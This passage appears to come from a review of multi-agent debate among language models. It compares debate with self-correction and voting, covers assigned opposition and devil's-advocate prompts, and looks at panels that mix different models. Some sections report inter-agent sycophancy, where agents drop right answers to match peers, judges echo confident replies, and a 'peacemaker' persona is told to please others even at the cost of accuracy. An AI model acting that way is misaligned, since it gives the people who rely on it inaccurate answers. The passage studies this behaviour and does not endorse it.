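A large gap here can come from lucky guesses rather than from knowledge the panel discarded. If ten agents guess at random among four options, at least one of them is right 94% of the time. A small gap can be just as misleading. The gap after debate was 22.3 points when each Qwen agent saw two peers and 13.7 points when each saw nine, but accuracy was 60.7% in both cases. Seeing more peers only removed minority answers, including correct ones.

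GSM-Hard is a better test because its answers are numbers, which agents rarely guess correctly. At Round 0, at least one Ministral agent was right on 57.0% of problems. That share fell to 53.0% after debate but rose to 67.0% after self-correction.

Ministral's panels ended 238 debates on these problems with a wrong answer. In 50.8% of these debates, at least one agent had been right at Round 0, with an average of 2.3 right agents out of ten. In the rest, no agent had been right, so protecting the Round 0 answers would not have helped. But peers did harm mostly in panels that already had a right answer. In the 100 cases where self-correction succeeded and debate failed, 96% of panels had begun with at least one right agent and 56% with a right majority.

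### Majorities lost and majorities corrected

A count of lost answers is only half of the account, because debate also rescues panels that start out wrong. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, count both. Three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions and then debate for three rounds. A collapse is a debate in which a right majority at Round 0 becomes a wrong one by the end, and a correction is the reverse. The results for GLM-4.6 on 200 MMLU-Pro questions were:

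| | Right majority at the end | Wrong majority at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right majority at Round 0 | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong majority at Round 0 | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% after debate, although eleven answers reversed. Of the 49 wrong final answers, 43 came from panels whose majority was wrong from the start. For this model, errors that debate failed to fix were therefore a larger problem than errors it caused.

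Across 6,925 MMLU-Pro debates, Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses. In 149 of them, the right majority first broke in Round 1. Ignoring the debate and keeping the Round 0 vote would still have lowered accuracy by 8.5 points for the open-weight models, which account for 6,525 of the debates, because it would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections.

That is a much better result for debate than Choi and colleagues found, but the coding rules may have inflated it. When all three agents gave different answers, the software treated the alphabetically first one as the majority. If the right answer was one of the other two, the panel counted as wrong at Round 0, and any later agreement on the right answer counted as a correction. Such ties affected about 10% of the majorities in the records that Li and colleagues checked. A vote among three answers is also a weak baseline for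 a debate that produces twelve.

Keeping the Round 0 vote only in risky debates is also hard. Disagreement at Round 0 is a good warning of collapse. Among panels that started with a correct majority, ranking debates by disagreement placed one that collapsed above one that did not about 88% of the time. But debate might also correct a panel that disagrees. Li and colleagues tried a rule that restored the Round 0 answer whenever the majority changed in Round 1. In a separate set of 1,255 debates with many collapses, the rule prevented 74 collapses and undid 56 corrections. All of the benefit came from four models that collapsed often, while for the other models the rule prevented no collapses and undid seven corrections.

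Li and colleagues also ran a self-reflection control, and its results differ from those of Bertalanič and Fortuna. Starting from the same Round 0 answers, agents that revised in private were 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than agents that debated, across twelve combinations of model and questions. Most of this difference arose because debate helped the panels of three settle on an answer. Private revision caused fewer collapses into a wrong answer but left more panels without a majority, and the scoring counted these ties as wrong. When each tie received the credit a random choice would earn, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 in favour of private revision.

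### Who abandons a wrong majority

A majority that starts out wrong can recover only if some of its members change their answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) measured how often this happens. Their agents, usually three to a panel, solved puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth, or may do either. The agents first assigned a role to every character and then debated the characters one at a time. Most panels mixed different models, so the results are only indirect evidence about copies of one model.

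Agents that began in a majority with the right answer ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a majority with a wrong answer, the rate was 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% for GPT-5 mini, but only 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Part of this gap may come from the other agents on their panels, since the models were on different panels and Flash-Lite's rates varied noticeably from one panel to another.

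Wu, Li and Li found that the share of roles assigned correctly was about 8.5 percentage points higher in panels that began without a clear majority than in other panels, after adjusting for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. An early wrong majority seems to be a worse starting point than open disagreement.

Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles that panels solved completely from 17.3% to 69.3%. However, the agents first answered for all the characters at once and then debated them one by one, and the experiment had no self-reflection control. Much of the improvement might therefore have come from working through the puzzle in steps rather than from peers.

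### Larger models and models that reason

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and none of these studies tested copies of the strongest models of 2026. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-32B on 100 GSM-Hard problems. Debate scored 58.6% and self-correction 63.0%. By the end of the debate, 96.5% of agents agreed. No panel changed its answer between the last two rounds, so any panel that was wrong before the last round stayed wrong. They take the high agreement as a sign that larger models conform more. But the agents also abandoned none of their right answers in the last round, and a larger model may give more consistent answers from the start.

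Among the commercial models that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.2% of its correct majorities, compared with 8.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost two of 93, Gemini 3 Flash one of 170 and GPT-5.4 mini one of 143. Sonnet's agents changed their answers about as often as Llama's did, so frequent changes alone don't make a panel lose a correct majority.

Some newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, debate raised accuracy on hard MMLU from 86% at Round 0 to 90%, and self-correction raised it to 87%. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered accuracy by a point. Li and colleagues tested several such models on 1,000 or 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions each, this time leaving ties out of both columns:

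| Model | Right majorities that became wrong | Wrong majorities that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24 of 737 (3.3%) | 17 of 241 (7.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 of 754 (1.2%) | 7 of 212 (3.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87 of 472 (18.4%) | 42 of 344 (12.2%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43 of 1,384 (3.1%) | 78 of 488 (16.0%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 33 of 1,491 (2.2%) | 49 of 402 (12.2%) |

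With more reasoning effort, panels of gpt-oss-20b began with more correct majorities and lost fewer of them, but they also corrected a smaller share of their wrong majorities. Panels of Qwen3-32B almost never lost a correct majority, and about 97% of their wrong majorities did not become correct.

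## Assigned opposition: telling an agent to disagree

Assigned opposition means instructing an agent to disagree or to defend the opposing side, whatever it would otherwise answer. It is an obvious remedy when a panel of copies settles on a wrong answer. Committees use devil's advocates in the same way, and psychologists have compared devil's advocates with authentic dissenters, members who hold the dissenting view.

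### Four instructions

Experiments on debate use at least four different instructions, all of which can pass for "telling an agent to disagree".

| Instruction | What the agent must do | May it end up agreeing? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opposite side | Reject a peer's conclusion and defend another | No |
| Always object | Dispute every point a peer makes | No |
| Test and concede | Try to refute the argument, and accept it if it holds | Yes |
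| Be less agreeable | Put accuracy ahead of harmony | Yes |

Only the first two are assigned opposition in the strict sense. Suppose a peer correctly answers 50 to the shop-price problem. An agent told to take the opposite side has to defend some other number. An agent told to always object has to dispute even the correct step 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. An agent told to test the argument can repeat the multiplication and agree. An agent told to be less agreeable doesn't have to look for flaws and only has to avoid giving in for the sake of harmony.

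Suppose an agent that tests arguments objects to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Its objection is evidence that an answer is wrong, because it is 3.5 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. An agent told to disagree objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so its objection alone is not evidence of an error. The objection can help only if it contains an argument that someone else recognises as good.

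### Degeneration of thought

The best-known early design with opposing debaters comes from Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They wanted to solve what they called degeneration of thought: once a model is confident in an answer, reflecting on it produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. To demonstrate this, they had agents either debate or reflect for five rounds and marked by hand whether each response contradicted the previous one. Responses seldom did when agents reflected and did more often when they debated, but the debaters' prompts had told them to disagree.

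The design has two debaters and a judge, usually copies of one model at temperature 0, so they differ only in their prompts and in what they have read. The affirmative debater answers first. The negative debater's prompt tells it that it disagrees with the affirmative side and must give its own reasons and answer. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced the right answer. If the judge has not found one after three rounds, it extracts an answer from the transcript.

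One of their examples is a question about how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds one turn to the tempting answer of three. Step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection both gave three, but the negative debater, which had to find fault with that answer, arrived at four. In this case, the instruction to disagree produced a competing answer, which copies that agree with each other lack.

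On 200 arithmetic puzzles of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with one answer, 27.5% after self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% with one answer. Human raters gave translations of Chinese sentences with ambiguous words 3.14 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 alone, 3.43 after self-reflection and 3.78 with debate.

Liang and colleagues chose both tasks because the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. An agent told to contradict the first answer has an advantage on such questions that it would not have elsewhere. Debate also beat the vote by only fifteen puzzles. Agents in Hao and colleagues' experiment and in *The Cost of Consensus* corrected many wrong answers by reconsidering alone, so degeneration of thought is not universal.

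Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement, using the sentences with ambiguous words. Some pressure to disagree was necessary for good translations. The strongest prompt told debaters that they "must disagree with each other on every point". It produced disagreement 98.8% of the time but did not give the best results. They suspect that constant disagreement turns the debate into a contest to win, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that a debater who must reject every point has to reject the good ones too.

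More rounds of opposition did not help either. When Liang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, translations scored best after the first round, but still lower than when the judge decided when to stop. Most debates that the judge could stop ended after one round, so the successful version of this design usually consists of one answer, one compulsory objection and a decision.

The judge tended to side with the negative debater. With three copies of GPT-4, it chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times, with nine ties. With GPT-3.5, the count was 104 to 87, which could be chance. Liang and colleagues believe this preference contributes to the gains, because the affirmative side is often wrong on hard questions. But the negative debater also speaks second in every round, and later work on debate between models found that speaking second is an advantage when a model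 is the judge.

### Personas from troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied a gentler intervention in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily, in conversations with users. Yao, Shang and colleagues define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its job in the debate. A sycophantic debater abandons a right answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a polished or confident response without assessing it.

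Their scale has eight personas, each a short system prompt. The level 8 prompt, "peacemaker", instructs the agent to please the others even if that means being factually inaccurate. The level 1 prompt, "troublemaker", instructs it to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing. Despite its name, the troublemaker prompt doesn't instruct the agent to object, so an agent that finds its peer's answer correct can agree and still follow the prompt fully.

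Yao and colleagues tried every combination of levels in debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B and between copies of each. The debates ran for five rounds. These are the accuracies, in percent, of two-agent panels without a judge on CommonsenseQA:

| Panel | Best single agent | No persona | Worst pair of personas | Best pair of personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen | 85.50 | 83.62 | 81.98 | 83.87 |
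| Qwen and Llama | 85.50 | 81.00 | 78.95 | 82.06 |

The Qwen copies did worst when both were peacemakers. The best pair of personas scored only a quarter of a point higher than no persona, and picking the best of 45 combinations would produce a gain that size even if personas had no effect. Neither panel was as accurate as a single Qwen agent. Personas had more effect on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for the mixed pair differed by 5.9 points.

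Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, based on the best combinations they found. The mix should preserve some disagreement while leaving the agents able to adopt a better answer. The results support the recommendation only loosely. In three-agent panels of one Llama and two Qwens, the best combination paired a peacemaker with troublemakers, but the mixed-model pair in the table did best when both agents were troublemakers. The more consistent finding is that all-peacemaker panels do badly.

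Adding a judge improved accuracy more than any persona did. Two copies of Qwen scored 66.60% on MMLU-Pro without a judge and 71.10% when another copy of Qwen chose between their answers. The judge's own persona hardly mattered. In mixed panels on CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed at roughly 86–87% as the judge's persona varied from level 1 to level 8, perhaps because a judge that reads two different answers cannot agree with both debaters.

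Yao and colleagues attribute failed debates to sycophancy, but their measures make this hard to establish. They count a "disagreement collapse" when a panel starts divided, with at least one agent correct, and does not end unanimously on the correct answer. For two Qwen copies on CommonsenseQA, this happened in 81.7% of such debates. The count includes panels that still disagreed at the end, where the correct agent may never have changed its answer. With a judge, the rate was 41.3%, but a judge always picks an answer, so the two rates measure different things.

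They also had GPT-5-mini rate how sycophantic each agent's replies were, from 0 to 100. Across the CommonsenseQA panels, this score correlated at 0.902 with how often agents abandoned right answers during disagreements. They instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. Switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one therefore tends to raise both numbers, which must account for some of the correlation.

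### Hostile instructions on opinion questions

An agent can write a disagreement without changing its answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured written disagreement and changes of answer separately on 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on politics and society. The questions have no accepted right answer; one asks whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl.

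Qian compared three sets of models:

- Same model: three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.
- Same family: GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol.
- Mixed family: GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines.

In Qian's study, members debated in pairs for four turns or in threes for five. On each turn, a member wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and stated its current answer to the survey question. Its peers saw only the reply. Each turn also had one of three tones: friendly, neutral or hostile. A friendly member looked for common ground and conceded readily, and a neutral one had no further instruction. A hostile member had to test every position, including its own. It could concede, but only if convinced after trying hard to refute the argument.

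The next table shows how members of two-member panels rated their agreement, as percentages of 300 replies for each tone and panel.

| Panel | Friendly: strongly agree | Neutral: strongly agree | Hostile: strongly agree | Hostile: leaning agree | Neutral: leaning disagree | Hostile: leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 71.3 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
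| Mixed family | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 43.7 |

Hostile instructions almost eliminated strong agreement in all panels. Copies moved to qualified agreement and leaned towards disagreement no more often than under the neutral prompt, while in mixed panels the share that leaned towards disagreement doubled. Three-member panels showed a similar contrast under hostile instructions, with 8.4% leaning towards disagreement among copies and 38.5% in mixed panels. Only 9 of all 7,797 replies expressed strong disagreement.

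Copies probably had less to disagree about, since they tend to start with similar answers for similar reasons. An agent that has to find weaknesses in a conclusion it shares can still criticise the reasons for it. In one hostile exchange, Terra rejected Inkling's arguments that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Terra then rated its agreement as strong, because the two had the same conclusion.

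The ratings may overstate how much the copies disagreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was given the replies without the ratings or the tone, classified 27.7% of the "leaning agree" replies from copies in two-member panels as strong agreement. In mixed panels, when its classifications differed from the members' own ratings, they more often indicated less agreement.

Members rarely changed their answers to the survey questions. In two-member debates, they changed their option on 4.1% of sampled turns in same-model panels, 5.2% in same-family panels and 4.8% in mixed ones. Qian compared each member's first and last answers and found no change in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the panel. Model diversity made the debates look more argumentative but did not make members more likely to change their answers.

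Members mostly changed their answers after openly conceding to a peer. When a peer had leaned towards disagreement and the member then strongly agreed with that peer, copies changed their answer in all 16 sampled cases and mixed-family members in 11 of 20. When members kept disagreeing, at most 3.1% changed their answer. Each member rated its agreement and gave its new answer in the same response, so the two should match, and the pattern can't be used to tell which argument caused the change.

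Qian looked for smaller shifts in the word probabilities of Qwen and Inkling, whose weights are public. Before each turn in the mixed pairs, he had the model pick a survey option and recorded the probability of its earlier choice. After a peer disagreed, this probability rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling. It changed much more when a member first stated its view. Qwen's probability for its chosen option was 45.9% when it had seen only the question and 93.0% from its first statement onward. Stating an answer appears to have raised its probability more than any later exchange lowered it.

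Arguments did weaken Qwen's support for its own wording. Qian had it rate its earlier statement from 1 to 7, once after reading the peer's argument and once after reading neutral filler of about the same length. When both sides were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 with the filler and 5.81 with the argument. In most cases, its most likely rating went from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". Inkling's ratings barely changed.

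### Forcing a member to take the other side

Hostile members could still agree, so Qian also tested true assigned opposition. He took 300 points in the mixed-family pairs' debates and told one member to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering, without telling the other member. He then compared the other member's next response with what it had written in the original debate.

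| Other member's response | Original debate | Forced opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees with the challenger | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Leans towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Changes its option | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Changes its main conclusion | 5.0% | 6.7% |

Every challenger disagreed as instructed, and 26.7% did so strongly. The agents they challenged mostly disagreed in return. The number of changed options differed by only about four cases in 300. Qwen's rating of its earlier statement fell to 5.54, compared with 6.26 in the original debates, but Qwen usually kept its answer. Qian did not repeat the test with copies, which might react differently. However, hostile instructions had only a small effect on copies, so there is little reason to expect a larger effect here.

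This stability is not an error on an opinion question, because there is no answer key to show that the first view was worse. A member that has heard no new consideration has no reason to drop its view, whereas an agent that keeps a wrong answer to a factual question after reading a sound correction has failed. A member that did change its opinion might have learned something or merely conformed, so Qian measures whether positions move and makes no claim about whether debate improves them.

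Parts of the design also made changes of position less likely. The prompt told members not to change their position just because they had to report it. Current models would probably give only one answer to some of the questions, such as the one about boys and girls at university. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents, by contrast, changed half of their answers on disputed exam questions after reading their peers' reasoning. The low rates of change on opinion questions therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for factual ones.

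Qian's explanation is that members work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so a peer can seldom raise a consideration that is new to them. In one of the rare cases where a member changed its answer, Terra first said that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling pointed out that people ordinarily read the survey question as asking whether same-sex relationships are acceptable, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Qian suggests giving members different information or tools instead of ordering them to disagree, but leaves testing this to later work. In *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of personas, arguing that agents with different personas often reason by the same methods.

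### Arguing against the model's own answer

A devil's advocate may argue badly because it does not believe its case. People disagree about whether models have beliefs, but experimenters can check which answers a model gives consistently. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions five times each, then reworded the questions and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which no model's stance changed with the wording, and treated those stances as the models' prior beliefs.

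The four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another. Each side had three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. In the main format, both sides wrote simultaneously, and each model argued both positions on every question. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, and Carro and colleagues converted its verdicts into chess-style ratings. All four models had higher ratings when defending their prior belief than when arguing against it.

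A second comparison gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that one model had written for the two sides of a question, without knowing which side the model favoured. It more often judged the argument against the model's belief to be clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues speculate that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so leads to more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt that the analogy holds for models.

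The judge's own opinions could explain why the believed side won. In the simultaneous debates, Haiku reached its usual verdict on a question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. On the question of whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, the debaters and Haiku probably start from the same answer, which also has the stronger case. Having each model argue both positions cancels differences in skill between models, but the side a model believes is still easier to defend. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's prior views, so the higher ratings don't prove that models argue less skilfully for an assigned side.

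GPT-5-chat's preferences suggest that models don't argue worse when they argue against their own answers. If so, a copy told to oppose its own answer will probably write a competent case, even on a factual question where that answer was right and the case supports a wrong one.

The same study tested speaking order. When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, it won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings. Liang and colleagues' negative debater may have had the same advantage.

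### What compulsory objection can cost

None of these experiments counted how many right answers a compulsory objection overturned and how many wrong ones it corrected. It is still possible to work out what the balance would have to be. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the objection, l the share of those that it overturns, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The objection raises accuracy only if (1 − p)c is greater than pl, or

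c/l > p/(1 − p).

On Liang and colleagues' puzzles, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 26% of the time, so the threshold is 0.35. Objections could be almost three times as likely to overturn a right answer as to correct a wrong one without lowering overall accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, so the threshold is 5.9, and objections would have to be about six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. An instruction to disagree that helped on trick questions could therefore do harm on ordinary ones, even if the objector argued equally well on both.

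Assigned opposition can overturn right answers, because a plausible false argument can persuade an agent, as Hao and colleagues' single-peer test showed. An agent that must always object has to make such an argument whenever the rest of the panel is right. An agent told to look for faults and agree if it finds none should do less harm. But because it is a copy of the same model, it may share the panel's mistake and fail to notice it.

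When every copy gives the same wrong answer, ordering one to take the opposite side guarantees a rival answer, which the milder instructions don't, though the rival answer may also be wrong. If all the copies choose the same wrong option out of ten, an objector that picks another option at random is right one time in nine. To do better than chance, it has to find the flaw in the shared answer, as the negative debater did with the rolling circle.

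An objector can also make a majority vote less accurate without persuading anyone. Suppose five copies choose between two answers, each is right with probability 0.6, and the software makes one of them switch its answer. If the other four keep their answers, the vote's chance of being right falls from 0.683 to 0.613. On a misleading question, where each copy is right with probability 0.4, the same switch raises it from 0.317 to 0.387. Leaving the objector out of the vote and settling ties by a coin toss gives 0.648 in the first case and 0.352 in the second. A panel can avoid this loss by counting the objector's Round 0 answer instead of the one it had to defend.

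## Panels built from different models or personas

A copy instructed to disagree rejects the panel's answer, but it must find a better one using the same weights as the other copies. A different model has different weights and usually different training data, so it makes different mistakes and can supply an answer that the copies lack. For example, if five copies all cancel the percentages in the shop-price problem and answer 48, a different model might multiply them and answer 50. An easier alternative to a mixed panel is to keep the copies and give each a different persona.

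### What different mistakes are worth

Copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so a vote among them has fewer independent voters than members. *Learning from Self-Debate* gives the effective number of voters as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their scores (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). With a correlation of 0.2, five voters count as 2.8. Adding copies soon stops helping because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is two when the correlation is 0.5.

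The formula describes the variance of an average and only roughly describes a vote. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and model A is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 60%, the correlation between its copies is 0.375, and the formula counts five copies as two independent voters. The vote of five copies is right only 57.7% of the time, which is worse than a single copy, although two independent voters should do no worse than one. The accuracy falls because voting raises the error rate on the harder half.

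The table shows the results of replacing two of the five copies with another model. The percentages after each model's name are its accuracy on the two halves.

| Panel | Vote, first half | Vote, second half | Vote, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of A (90, 30) | 99.1% | 16.3% | 57.7% |
| Three of A, two of B (30, 90) | 85.5% | 57.1% | 71.3% |
| Three of A, two of C (10, 70) | 77.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
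| Three of A, two of D (70, 10) | 96.3% | 6.7% | 51.5% |

B is as accurate as A overall, so the entire 13.6-point gain comes from the difference in their mistakes. C is right only 40% of the time, but it still helps slightly because it is good at what A is bad at. D is as accurate as C but makes the panel worse because it struggles with the same questions as A. Real models are unlikely to have such opposite strengths, since they learn from much of the same public text.

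All these gains come from voting without debate. A mixed panel that debates should therefore have to beat two alternatives that use the same number of answers. The first is its best member sampled repeatedly. If the panel does worse than that, including the weaker members hurt more than their different mistakes helped. The second is a vote among the same models, and if the panel does worse than that, the debate added nothing.

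### Gains from mixing

The best-known early mixed panel is RECONCILE, which Chen and colleagues built from three 2023 models, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence level. The agents then read everyone's explanations, grouped by answer, and revise their own answers until all agree or three rounds have passed. A vote weighted by adjusted confidence decides the final answer. On most benchmarks, each agent also sees four human explanations for each of the other models, chosen because they had led that model to correct a wrong answer. These explanations are meant to teach the agent how to convince the other models.

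RECONCILE scored 11.4 points above the best debate among copies of one model on a test of reasoning about dates, where agents had no human explanations to read. It also beat GPT-4 by 3.4 points on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated steps. GPT-4 was not on the panel for that result. Chen and colleagues report that using different models contributed more to the gains than any other part of the system.

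The debate baselines used only copies of ChatGPT, though, so the 11.4 points include any benefit from abilities that Bard and Claude 2 had and ChatGPT lacked. A variant that included DeepSeekMath, a model specialised in mathematics, is more informative because it was compared with DeepSeekMath working alone. It scored 8 points above both DeepSeekMath and GPT-4 on MATH. Each comparison used 100 questions.

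Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, turned to mixed panels after finding that debate among copies performed badly. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks and compared each method with a single agent told to think step by step. No method did significantly better than the single agent in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They somewhat overstate how badly debate performed with GPT-4o-mini. They write that Du's method scored below the single agent on all nine benchmarks, but in their figures it scored higher on GSM8K (94.9% against 93.6%) and MATH (75.4% against 72.9%) and tied on MMLU-Pro.

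Their remedy, Heter-MAD, can be applied to any debate method. Each time an agent has to respond, the software picks a model at random from a set of candidates. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved all the methods they tried. But random selection changes the panel's ability as well as its variety. An agent that draws equally from a model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time will be right 70% of the time before it reads any other agent's answer. It will therefore look better than copies of the weaker model and worse than copies of the stronger. Same-model debate is also a weak baseline, since it so often failed to beat a single agent.

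A more detailed experiment has the same difficulty. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debate difficult MATH problems, then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The first three rows of the table show what agents did after one exchange, as a percentage of all their answers.

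| | Three Llamas | Two Llamas and gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent changed its answer | 12.3% | 42.2% |
| Changed to the right answer | 1.3% | 27.3% |
| Changed to a wrong answer | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Average accuracy at the end | 42% | 71% |

Nilayam and colleagues emphasise that the share of changes ending in a wrong answer fell from 89% to 35%. This was because agents made many more good changes, while the number of bad ones rose slightly. Their count of bad changes includes moves from one wrong answer to another, so it is broader than harmful adoption. The share also fell when gpt-oss joined two copies of GPT-4.1 (from 74% to 59%) and when a small Gemma model joined two small Llamas on GSM8K (from 84% to 75%).

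These agents evidently could use a good answer when a peer supplied one, and copies that share an error can't supply each other with one. But gpt-oss-120b is presumably better at mathematics than Llama 3.1 70B, so two Llamas reading its solutions would improve even if the models tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. The final 71% also seems to include gpt-oss's own answers. Someone with access to gpt-oss could skip the panel and ask it directly.

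### Mixed panels against their best member

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of different models with panels of a single model, drawing both from the same set of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It tested three methods: ordinary debate, Liang's debate between an affirmative and a negative side, and a method that gives each agent a different way of reasoning. The figures are average accuracies on three text benchmarks and three that combine text with images.

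| Method and benchmarks | Worst same-model panel | Mixed panel | Best same-model panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Opposing sides, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different reasoning methods, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary debate, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Opposing sides, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different reasoning methods, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

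The mixed panel scored between the best and worst same-model panels in four rows, tied with the best in one, and beat the best in one. That win is doubtful because in the benchmark's main results, which cover the same method and datasets, copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B average 49.5, almost exactly the mixed panel's score. Mixing did protect against choosing a bad model. On image questions, the panel built from the worst model scored below 30% in every row, while the mixed panels scored far above that. This might be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but a small test set would usually identify the best one.

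*M3MAD-Bench* also explains why mixing seemed promising. It attributes 65 of 100 hand-sorted failed debates to agents reinforcing one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate, but the final step didn't select it. Agents with different knowledge should help most with the first kind of failure, if they make different assumptions. But Li, Duan and colleagues conclude that different models often don't reason differently enough.

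A weak member can also do harm during the debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in panels of three. As single agents, the models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% respectively on MMLU. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the Round 0 vote, then the accuracy after two rounds of debate.

| Panel | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
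|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Three Llama agents lost three to five points by debating. When a Mistral agent replaced one of them, the loss grew to seven to eight points, even though the two stronger agents could outvote the weaker one. Wynn and colleagues report that agents often switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning, and that weaker agents disrupted stronger ones.

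Including three further combinations, they tested seven mixed panels on three benchmarks. Panels scored lower after debate than in their Round 0 vote in 15 of the 21 cases. The average change was a loss of 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for the same-model panels, so mixing models hardly altered the effect of debate. A mixed panel that debated beat both its own Round 0 vote and a vote among three copies of its best member in only one case, two GPTs and a Llama on GSM8K, which won by 0.6 points with a standard error of 1.3.

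The panel with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU from debate. But its vote before debate was almost 25 points below a single GPT agent, so debate recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost by including the weaker members.

### Mixed panels against a vote among the same models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* has the largest comparison between debate and a vote among the same models. It tested 80 panels, each made up of three different models from a pool of 19 small ones. Each panel debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions. Across four benchmarks, debate scored 88.4% and the vote scored 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). The difference was almost the same on a second set of questions.

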